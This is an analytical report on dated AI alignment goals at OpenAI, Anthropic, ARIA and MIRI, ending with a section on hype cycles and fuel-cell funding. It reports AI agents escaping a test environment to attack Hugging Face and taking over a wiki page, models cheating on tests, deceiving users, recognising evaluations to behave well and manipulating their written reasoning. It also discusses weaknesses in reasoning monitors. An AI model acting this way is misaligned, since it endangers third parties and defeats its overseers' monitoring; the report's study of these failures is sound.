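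OpenAI also set up a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers in December 2023. Two more papers co-written by Leike appeared in June 2024, after the team had closed. In one, the researchers trained a model to criticize code, much as Leike had described to Filan, and reviewers preferred its comments to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. In the other, they extracted 16 million recurring patterns from GPT-4's internal activity but could interpret only some of them. This was a respectable amount of work for ten months, but the research was at an early stage, and one of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

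### What happened to the 20% pledge?

Leike told Filan that OpenAI had chosen 20% because it was large enough to show the company was serious and small enough to leave room for training new models. He thought this share might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. The phrase "secured to date" covered the computers OpenAI could already use and those it had ordered.

This still left the size of the pledge very unclear, because it depended heavily on how the wording was read. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, used that amount in the first year, and then tripled its supply every year. Over four years it would have 4,000 units in total.

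| Reading of the pledge | Units for alignment over four years | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI would have | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |

The first reading doesn't fit the words "secured to date", but a casual reader could easily arrive at it. The largest figure is 40 times the smallest.

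#### The refused requests

Kahn's sources said the team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra processors for new projects between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said the vice president of research, Bob McGrew, relayed the refusals, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was among those involved in the decisions.

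All of this comes from the same half-dozen anonymous people who said the team never came close to 20%. They told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements did include a clause under which people who criticized the company could lose their shares. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Most of the sources said the team's trouble getting computing power grew worse after November 2023, but one said the team had been short of it from the start.

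Leike supported part of the account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He did not give a figure. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

#### OpenAI's later version

In a letter in the summer of 2024 (US Senate, 2024), a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge of "20 percent of its computing resources" for AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said it was upholding the pledge, which it described as "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August that NDTV reproduced.

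OpenAI was right that it had not reserved the whole 20% for one team. In the announcement, it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike made the same distinction when he told Filan that the computing power was dedicated to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

But OpenAI had pledged the resources to superintelligence alignment, not to safety in general. It wrote on the same page that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, the pledge becomes much easier to keep. OpenAI may still be able to keep even the narrower version, since it has until July 2027 and 20% of its 2023 computing power is probably a small part of what it has now. Outsiders can't check either version without figures on how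 OpenAI divides its computing power.

The 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge is easy to confuse with a more recent figure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate of how much extra compute its new monitoring uses. That compute goes to watching the systems OpenAI is building now, while the 2023 pledge was for research on much more capable ones.

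### How the team ended

In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever no longer helped direct the team and nobody else on it had enough influence to argue successfully for its computing budget.

Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days. In a farewell post quoted by Fortune (2024), Sutskever predicted that the company would make artificial general intelligence safe and useful to people. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its main priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

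Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development over preparing theoretical methods for future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. The move is defensible because researchers who work beside the people building new models can test their ideas on those models, but it left no team whose main job was to meet the 2027 deadline.

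A former employee named Campbell later testified in court that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was going to disband the team, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The May 2024 reports are better evidence of the timing because journalists wrote them the week of the reported closure.

### How much alignment research can AI do?

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team and pursues much the same plan. In January, Leike (2026) wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". During 2025, Anthropic's model Claude had gone from writing little of his colleagues' research code to writing almost all of it. It could run standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the reading of other models' transcripts. It had also passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic gives applicants for alignment jobs.

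According to a footnote in the essay, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll in late 2025 that they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The upper figure would imply that three people with the tools are worth four without them, so the tools raise each person's output by roughly a third. That is a useful gain, but far less than the hundredfold increase Leike had described in 2023.

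Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by August 2026 OpenAI's research division was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. If an agent's day were as productive as a person's, agents would be doing about three-quarters of the work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, most of which is not about alignment.

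#### Doing research and judging it

Some alignment problems come with a score that an AI system can try to improve. In a weak-to-strong experiment, for example, researchers can measure how much of the gap the strong model recovers. Leike argued in his January essay that automated researchers could therefore be useful before they had good judgment. For other problems, he thought people could probably write grading criteria and refine them until a system could no longer easily score well without producing something interesting.

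Much of the remaining work has no such score. Leike wrote that Anthropic had made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult tasks with no clear measure of success, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of the year. He counts automated alignment research among them. Anthropic did not really know why its methods had not helped, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it could grade did not benefit from reasoning.

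This casts some doubt on one of the assumptions behind the 2023 plan. Leike told Filan that it is "fundamentally easier to evaluate alignment research than it is to do it", and he based scalable oversight on that principle. It may well hold for a finished paper, because a reader can examine the experiments and results. But judging a proposal means predicting whether an idea will matter, and Leike acknowledged in the same interview that experts disagreed about which directions were most promising.

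In January he suggested that models could make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and repeating those experiments several times. He argued that automating the engineering would let people get much more done, even if they still made all the decisions that require taste.

One reader commented on the essay that this could hide mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors and criticize one another. If copies of the same model write the code, choose what to plot and check the results, they may all miss the same error. Repeating an experiment does not help if all the copies misinterpret the results in the same way. The objection seems serious, and companies could test it by having unrelated models and human researchers check a sample of the work.

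*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that present alignment isn't good enough to leave the remaining work to an automated researcher. It says the field needs many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and the behaviour of large groups of agents, rather than one clever idea. AI can help with these experiments without being a "magic bullet". Companies will also keep giving AI more important work in the meantime, so they can't wait for it to solve alignment.

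Under Leike's original timetable, the automated researcher should have been mostly finished by mid-2026. It was not, and OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the superalignment goal is due. The delay is hard to blame on slow AI progress in general. But if models still lack the judgment that alignment research needs, Leike's allowance for missing capabilities could apply to that part of the work.

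### Has anyone solved alignment?

Leike was more optimistic in January 2026 than he had ever been. Early in 2025 he had grown nervous about models that cheated on tests and deceived their users, and he wrote an internal memo about it. Later models behaved much better. Anthropic measures this by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour in another while a third judges the result. By late 2025 the company's training had reduced how often models acted against their users in pursuit of a goal to "essentially 0" in these and similar tests. Leike calls the method "very imperfect" but the best available.

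He also said this was alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what today's models produce. In 2023 he had set out to align systems whose work people cannot follow, and he said that "to this day it is an unsolved problem". He argued that people may only need to build an automated researcher they can trust to solve it for them. OpenAI's 2023 plan was also to build such a researcher, but the company committed to solving the problem as well.

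Later evidence from OpenAI was less encouraging. In the summer, a group of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, treats this as a failure of generalization. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that clearly went against the spirit of their training. Pachocki says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of when a model will apply what it has learned to a new situation, and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

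OpenAI therefore depends heavily on monitoring, above all on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable because models can do more without writing anything down, they are better at manipulating their written reasoning, and that reasoning increasingly mixes with messages OpenAI has to supervise. He hopes researchers can make written reasoning easier to monitor and combine it with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity. Even so, he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

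Pachocki himself says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Although he wasn't addressing whether OpenAI had met its 2023 goal, a company that needs to slow down because it cannot adequately align or monitor its present models has not learned how to align much more capable ones. His judgment is also somewhat more credible because it goes against his employer's commercial interest in moving quickly.

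#### Would the community accept a solution?

Leike told Filan that his team had to convince the wider machine learning and safety community because it is easy to persuade yourself of something you have an incentive to believe. He wanted independent assessors to check how dangerous the models were and whether his team had succeeded.

In early 2026 that community was more hopeful than before, but still too divided to have accepted a solution. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Other researchers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, thought the hardest part would come with systems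 smarter than people.

Outsiders may soon be better able to judge progress. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. The assessors can publish their own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Because they will assess present systems, a favourable report would not show that the same methods work on a superintelligence, and the monitoring problems will make that harder to show.

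### Does anyone still own the goal?

One view is that the goal still stands even though the team no longer exists. OpenAI said from the start that many teams would contribute, and several now work on parts of the original plan. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, describes a team that studies whether models' written reasoning is clear enough to support scalable oversight. Pachocki says that one of the company's three main priorities is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international research fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute. If Leike's group at Anthropic solved the problem by July 2027, most people would care very little which company he worked for.

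The other view is that the goal lapsed when its owners left, because a goal with a deadline needs someone who is still trying to meet it. Pachocki does not mention the 2023 goal in his essay or give any date for solving alignment. OpenAI's recent statements are about conditions for proceeding. The company now requires its models to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use, and says it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman have gone further by calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

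The second view seems closer to the truth about the date, and the first about the research. The work OpenAI described in 2023 continues, probably with far more computing power than the original team had. Waiting for evidence of safety may also be wiser than promising a solution by a particular month, provided the company does wait. But in these statements OpenAI has neither withdrawn the four-year goal nor named anyone now responsible for it. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it fell short, but he now works for a competitor. In July 2027, OpenAI's present leaders will decide whether to report on a goal that other people set.

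## How do other dated goals in AI alignment compare?

In October 2025 Altman set a newer goal for OpenAI, an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had one. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has a target for 2027 that nobody has defined precisely. A British funding agency dropped several milestones because AI improved faster than it expected, and a Californian institute told its donors that its main project had largely failed.

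### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as an AI system that works under people's direction and can complete "well-defined research tasks", some of them long enough to occupy an experienced person for several days. The company said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The definition also sets no pass rate, so a system that completed a third of such tasks might qualify as easily as one that completed nine-tenths.

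Most of the evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000 worth. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long agents run, though Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it is easy to hear it as three extra researchers for each person. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and one person can run several agents at once. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for 6.2 hours each has used 3.1 agent-workdays, even if two of the agents produced nothing useful.

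OpenAI also measured success by having an AI system judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Agents needed human help with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, but this doesn't contradict the definition, since interns need supervision. However, those hours are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would take, so the tasks are at most a day's work, while the definition includes tasks that take several days. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI had said in advance how many multi-day tasks the system must complete, and with how much help.

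To its credit, OpenAI published the intervention figure and explained its methods. It also warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures suggest. But it has a commercial reason to publicize the numbers, and it repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, a post about what businesses can gain from its products. The goal was probably met as worded, because it required so little. Meeting it therefore gives little indication of how close OpenAI is to its 2028 goal.

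#### A capability goal with uses in alignment

Both of OpenAI's newer goals concern what an AI system can do, and a system could meet either without being aligned. They matter to alignment because, as OpenAI argues, an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Leike's 2023 plan depended on the same idea.

Some automated alignment research already works. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that outperformed human researchers at proposing ideas and running weak-to-strong experiments like those in the Superalignment team's main paper. But in another study on the blog, teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those found by single agents. Automated researchers can therefore become more capable without becoming more trustworthy.

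Over the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Days before OpenAI declared the intern goal met, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed this, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough. This condition is sensible, but if March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the research was too difficult or OpenAI held back for safety. OpenAI could reduce this problem by saying now what evidence would make it stop.

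### Anthropic's interpretability aim for 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, which pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Developers can read every number, but they don't know what most of them mean, because training produced the model's behaviour and nobody wrote it line by line.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained how researchers had begun to make sense of neural networks. In early work on image models, researchers found single neurons that responded to recognizable things. A car-detecting neuron, for example, responded to wheels below the body of the car. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents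 more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

Researchers separate the concepts by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which learns to represent the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. Researchers can also trace how features act on one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps produce "Austin".

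#### What the aim says

Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In a separate forecast, he bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. The goal is due several years before he confidently expected the full technology.

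"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the deadline may be four weeks away or almost thirteen months away. Amodei did not say how reliable the detection must be, or who would decide. "Most" is particularly hard to test, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. A method that finds six problems has found most of them if the model has ten, but very few if it has a hundred.

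Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting flaws in models. In one experiment that Amodei described, one team gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. Repeating this with many flaws would give a detection rate, although planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

Amodei also used the essay to ask for people and policies. He told researchers it was an ideal time to join the field, urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to invest more, and argued that limits on chip exports to China could give interpretability an extra year or two to mature. He said success was more likely if the whole scientific community took part. This makes the essay promissory rhetoric as defined here, though Amodei was also open about how little researchers understood.

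#### Progress by late 2026

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example of useful detection from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8%.

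Other tests had missed this problem, so the result supports Amodei's case for looking inside models. It is also a reason to be careful with near-zero scores such as those Leike reported. But changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues say ruling these out is a central difficulty in such work. The method was also very simple, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of effort.

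Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The autoencoders were good at revealing unexpected things inside a model but less useful when researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team has since given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now works on specific safety problems, trying the simplest methods first. The team doesn't rule out that the older, more ambitious approach could work with more time.

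Neel Nanda, who leads this work, helped found the field. Introducing an interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said interpretability had generated "enormous hype" and grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

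Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, but over the past year has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, as Pachocki also warned. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved in particular incidents.

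Anthropic may still be pursuing its 2027 aim despite these changes. Detecting a problem may not require a complete explanation of the model, so the narrower approach could even reach the goal sooner. But the shift suggests that cataloguing a model's features and circuits, the method that made Amodei optimistic in 2025, has produced practical results more slowly than he hoped.

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that ordinary design faults and weak tools, not superposition, explain the tangled neurons in a much-studied image model. He reports that with the design fixed, people can easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer, up from almost none. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for the largest language models, full reverse-engineering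 may be more realistic than Nanda thinks. Even then, labeling every neuron would not show that researchers can spot deception, which may involve many neurons that look harmless individually.

#### A smaller goal that Anthropic did report on

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. In the May version, Anthropic said that by 1 October 2026 it would systematically check its training data and its models' behaviour against its "constitution", a document setting out how Claude should behave. It also said it would use interpretability in those assessments and test its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

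On 19 October Anthropic reported mixed results. Interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely running the new check on training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews missed. The company retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which alignment goals are most useful.

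By contrast, Anthropic met another roadmap goal more than two months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards better than the people the company pays to do so. In 24 comparisons involving biological weapons questions, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and tied once. Anthropic judged both goals itself, but this one had a much clearer test, because counting successful attacks is easier than deciding whether a model is aligned.

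### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £59 million on a different approach. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed using powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks mathematical proofs of safety. For an electricity grid, it would work as follows:

1. Experts and AI systems build a mathematical model of the grid.
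2. They set a limit on risk. In one example, the chance that the AI harms someone who would otherwise have been safe must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the grid's controller stays within the limit.
4. A simple, trusted program checks the proof before anyone uses the controller.

The guarantee covers only the dangers included in the mathematical model, so people have to audit that model carefully. Dalrymple aimed to show by the end of the programme that AI could outperform existing operations in at least one field where using it fully would be worth billions of pounds.

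ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April, added dates. Researchers would finish specifying the mathematical language by September 2026, engineers would complete the software by August or September 2027, and teams would deliver usable products or real pilot projects by the end of 2027. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit, new or existing, for the machine learning, but warned that it might fund nobody if no applicant was good enough.

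ARIA did end up awarding the £18 million to nobody, but for a different reason. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought they would soon have many of the abilities that the money was meant to develop. ARIA paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals, then stopped the competition and moved the money to software tools. This made some milestones impossible to meet as written. For instance, the winning organization was supposed to approve the software requirements in May 2026 and take over the finished code in 2027.

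ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, AI progress had disproved its assumption that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, keeps the end date of December 2027 in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, but defines success as "credible proof points" on important systems. She also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

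ARIA's reason for changing course is unusual, because most of the programmes described earlier changed their dates when progress was slower than planned. It is also fairly credible, since Dalrymple could cite measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, that also showed models improving faster than expected. Continuing to pay for something that companies would soon supply anyway would have been wasteful. But the new measure of success is vaguer than the original, so it will be harder to judge in 2027 whether the programme achieved enough.

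### MIRI's report to its donors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was based in Berkeley, California, set no public date for its main project. In 2017 it began looking for a new way to build AI that would be easier to align than neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in many small steps. MIRI kept most of this research private, so donors could not judge it for themselves. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results.

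A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress in the institute's main research. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI had set no date, but Soares thought alignment research as a whole was "working under a deadline", since results would be too late if they came after highly capable AI.

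MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) repeated to a wider audience that the work had produced less than expected and that the institute was scaling it back. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or began new experiments. MIRI decided against a formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to wait until its plans were "more solid". In its 2024 update, MIRI said it had scaled back its ambitions in alignment research in 2021 and 2022. By 2024 it was hiring for public communications and research on AI governance.

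This is close to what Leike said his team would do if it missed its goal. Donors had to take MIRI's word for the failure, as they had for the earlier progress, but an organization that depends on donations has little reason to exaggerate its failures. MIRI's self-assessment is therefore more convincing than OpenAI's favourable grade for the research intern. Being frank was also less risky for MIRI because it had already received about $6.4 million that year, most of what it spent.

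### The goals side by side

Superalignment is the only one of these goals for which the organization named judges outside itself.

| Result | Date | Conditions | Judge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment: solve the core technical challenges (OpenAI) | July 2027 | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | The machine learning and safety community | Not yet due. OpenAI closed the team in 2024 |
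| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | September 2026 | People direct the work | OpenAI | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Adequate safeguards | Nobody outside OpenAI named | Not yet due |
| Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems (Anthropic) | "By 2027" | More likely with a wider scientific effort | Nobody named | Useful in some cases, with no evidence that it detects most problems |
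| Systematic checks against Claude's constitution (Anthropic) | 1 October 2026 | None stated | Anthropic | Partly met, then retired |
| Usable products or pilots with safety guarantees (ARIA) | End of 2027 | £59 million for the whole programme | ARIA | Not yet due. ARIA has changed the plan and the main application |
| A new foundation for AI that people can align (MIRI) | None | Donations | MIRI's leaders | "Largely failed", according to MIRI in 2020 |

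## What happens to funding when expectations fall?

Funding does not always fall when expectations do. German-language newspapers lost interest in fuel cells after 2001, yet most of the companies involved kept developing them and public funding programmes multiplied. But British support for AI research shrank for about a decade after one critical report in 1973. The outcome seems to depend a lot on who is paying and how far they have already committed themselves.

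### How often does the full hype cycle appear?

Gartner's curve implies that recovery follows disappointment. If this happened regularly, funders could wait out a collapse of enthusiasm.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for the energy and utility industries, published between 2003 and 2009. They compared three of the technologies (tidal power, solar panels and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and recommended basing it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position instead of agreeing on one.

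Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked in Gartner's data for technologies that had gone through the cycle, and found inconsistencies in its reports. They still think it worth studying how expectations peak, fall and recover, but within older models of how technologies develop. Their paper doesn't independently confirm the first one, because Steinert worked on both and they use the same 46 technologies. Seven years of charts is also a short period for energy technologies, some of which even Gartner would expect to need a decade or two.

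In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the technology investor Michael Mullany found that more than 200 technologies had appeared on Gartner's general charts, about a quarter of them for only one year. Very few entered early and then moved through the phases in the expected order, and Gartner was late to spot most of the technologies that became important.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a 2024 column in The Economist, extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both estimates describe the same group, about 20 in every 100 technologies fall into the trough and recover, 30 fall in and never recover, and 50 never fall in.

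#### Why the curve looks more common than it is

Anyone who starts from technologies in wide use today will find the 20 that recovered and miss the 30 that did not. Railways and the internet are often cited, and both fit the curve well. Investors lost fortunes in Britain's railway crash and in the dotcom crash of 2000, but the tracks and fibre-optic cables remained useful. Carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers also went from excitement to disappointment, but people rarely cite them as evidence of what happens after expectations fall.

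Even counting complete cycles takes judgment. Mullany named cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that had followed the curve, but according to the column, cloud computing rose steadily with no bust, and home 3D printing went bust and had not recovered. The column also described the curve as a poor guide to whether AI would overcome a recent loss of enthusiasm. Investment in AI and its use have since grown enormously, but this is little evidence for the curve, because AI had barely entered a trough.

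van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared three very different technologies: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. Internet telephony offered a cheaper way to do something people already did every day. Superconductivity was a laboratory discovery in search of uses. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that carried electricity without resistance when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap, and newspapers were soon discussing levitating trains. The ceramics turned out to be brittle and very hard to make into long wires.

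Van Lente and his colleagues concluded that hype patterns vary a lot, and that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. Gene therapy's backers, for example, could lose confidence in one vector and still believe that doctors would eventually treat disease by changing genes. If backers' hopes all depend on one product, they have much less reason to continue when it fails.

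Computer models can produce Gartner's hype-cycle curve. In *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, expectations respond to a technology's performance and are amplified by the media. In early simulations, they overshoot roughly as Gartner's curve does, but the paper's introduction describes the real-world evidence as mixed. A simulation can show that this mechanism might cause a hype cycle, but not how often hype cycles happen.

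### Fuel cells after the peak

A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it. Stationary fuel cells supply buildings with electricity and heat, and around 2000 many people expected small ones to replace household boilers. Ruef and Markard (2005) examined what German-language newspapers wrote about stationary fuel cells and what happened to work on them when the excitement ended.

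Coverage rose sharply from 1997, peaked in 2001 and then collapsed. At the peak, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published 120 articles on fuel cells in one year. (It had published 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales.)

The predictions in these articles also changed. Between 1999 and 2001 the papers treated market success as imminent, particularly for home units of less than 10 kilowatts. Some manufacturers had expected to start selling in 2001 and did not, but journalists didn't hold this against them and kept reporting that sales were about to begin, so a missed date did not end the hype by itself. From 2002 the forecasts became vaguer, and nobody expected a market before 2010.

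Figures published in 2003 explain the change. The managing director of Vaillant, a German boiler maker, said that fuel-cell heating would be competitive only at about €1,000 per kilowatt, and that the company did not know when it would reach that figure. Two months later the Frankfurter Allgemeine put the manufacturing cost at €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt of electrical output. The units lasted about two years, compared with twenty for a conventional boiler.

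#### What companies and governments did next

Development work continued after newspaper coverage collapsed. The number of specialist conference days peaked in 2002, a year after the coverage did, and then fell only moderately. Until about 2000, only Vaillant and the Swiss firm Sulzer Hexis were working on home units, but several other European boiler makers then joined them. German authorities started so many new schemes from 2002 that by 2005 almost every federal state had its own programme for hydrogen and fuel cells.

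*Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments* (Konrad and Ruef, 2007) followed the companies' projects until 2006. Vaillant had put 56 units into field tests, and a subsidiary of the British group Baxi had 15 in an advanced trial. There was no more news of two other projects. Sulzer closed its fuel-cell business in 2005 after installing more than 100 units, but the work continued under the name Hexis, with four units of a new model being tested.

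Konrad and Ruef give two reasons why the work continued. People had lowered their expectations of the home heating unit but still believed in the wider goals it was meant to serve, such as protecting the climate and securing energy supplies. The hype years had also left behind research networks, associations and public funding schemes, which continued after newspapers turned to other topics. This fits van Lente's account of promises turning into requirements.

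Ruef and Markard concluded in their final analysis, published in 2010, that the disappointment had left innovation work largely unaffected. That may be a little too strong, because funding responds slowly to changes in expectations. Officials often need a year or more to prepare a programme, so some schemes that opened in 2002 probably reflect the optimism of 2001, and a programme usually runs for its planned term once it has started. Some of the apparent resilience could therefore be due to this delay. The researchers also did not directly measure how expectations affected anyone's decisions.

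Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) found in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* that the pace and direction of fuel cell work changed. How strongly an organization reacted depended on its role in the field, how fuel cells fitted its strategy and how much it needed outsiders' approval. A boiler maker worried about losing its main market had more reason to continue than a firm that had joined partly for its image.

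Attention and money also moved at different times. Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016) suggest in *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations* that the excitement over graphene be described as a wave that passed through science, policy and markets rather than as a single cycle. Fuel cells seem to have followed a similar pattern. Newspaper coverage peaked first, conferences a year later and public money later still. In 2007, six years after the press had lost interest, Germany began a ten-year national programme with about €700 million of federal money.

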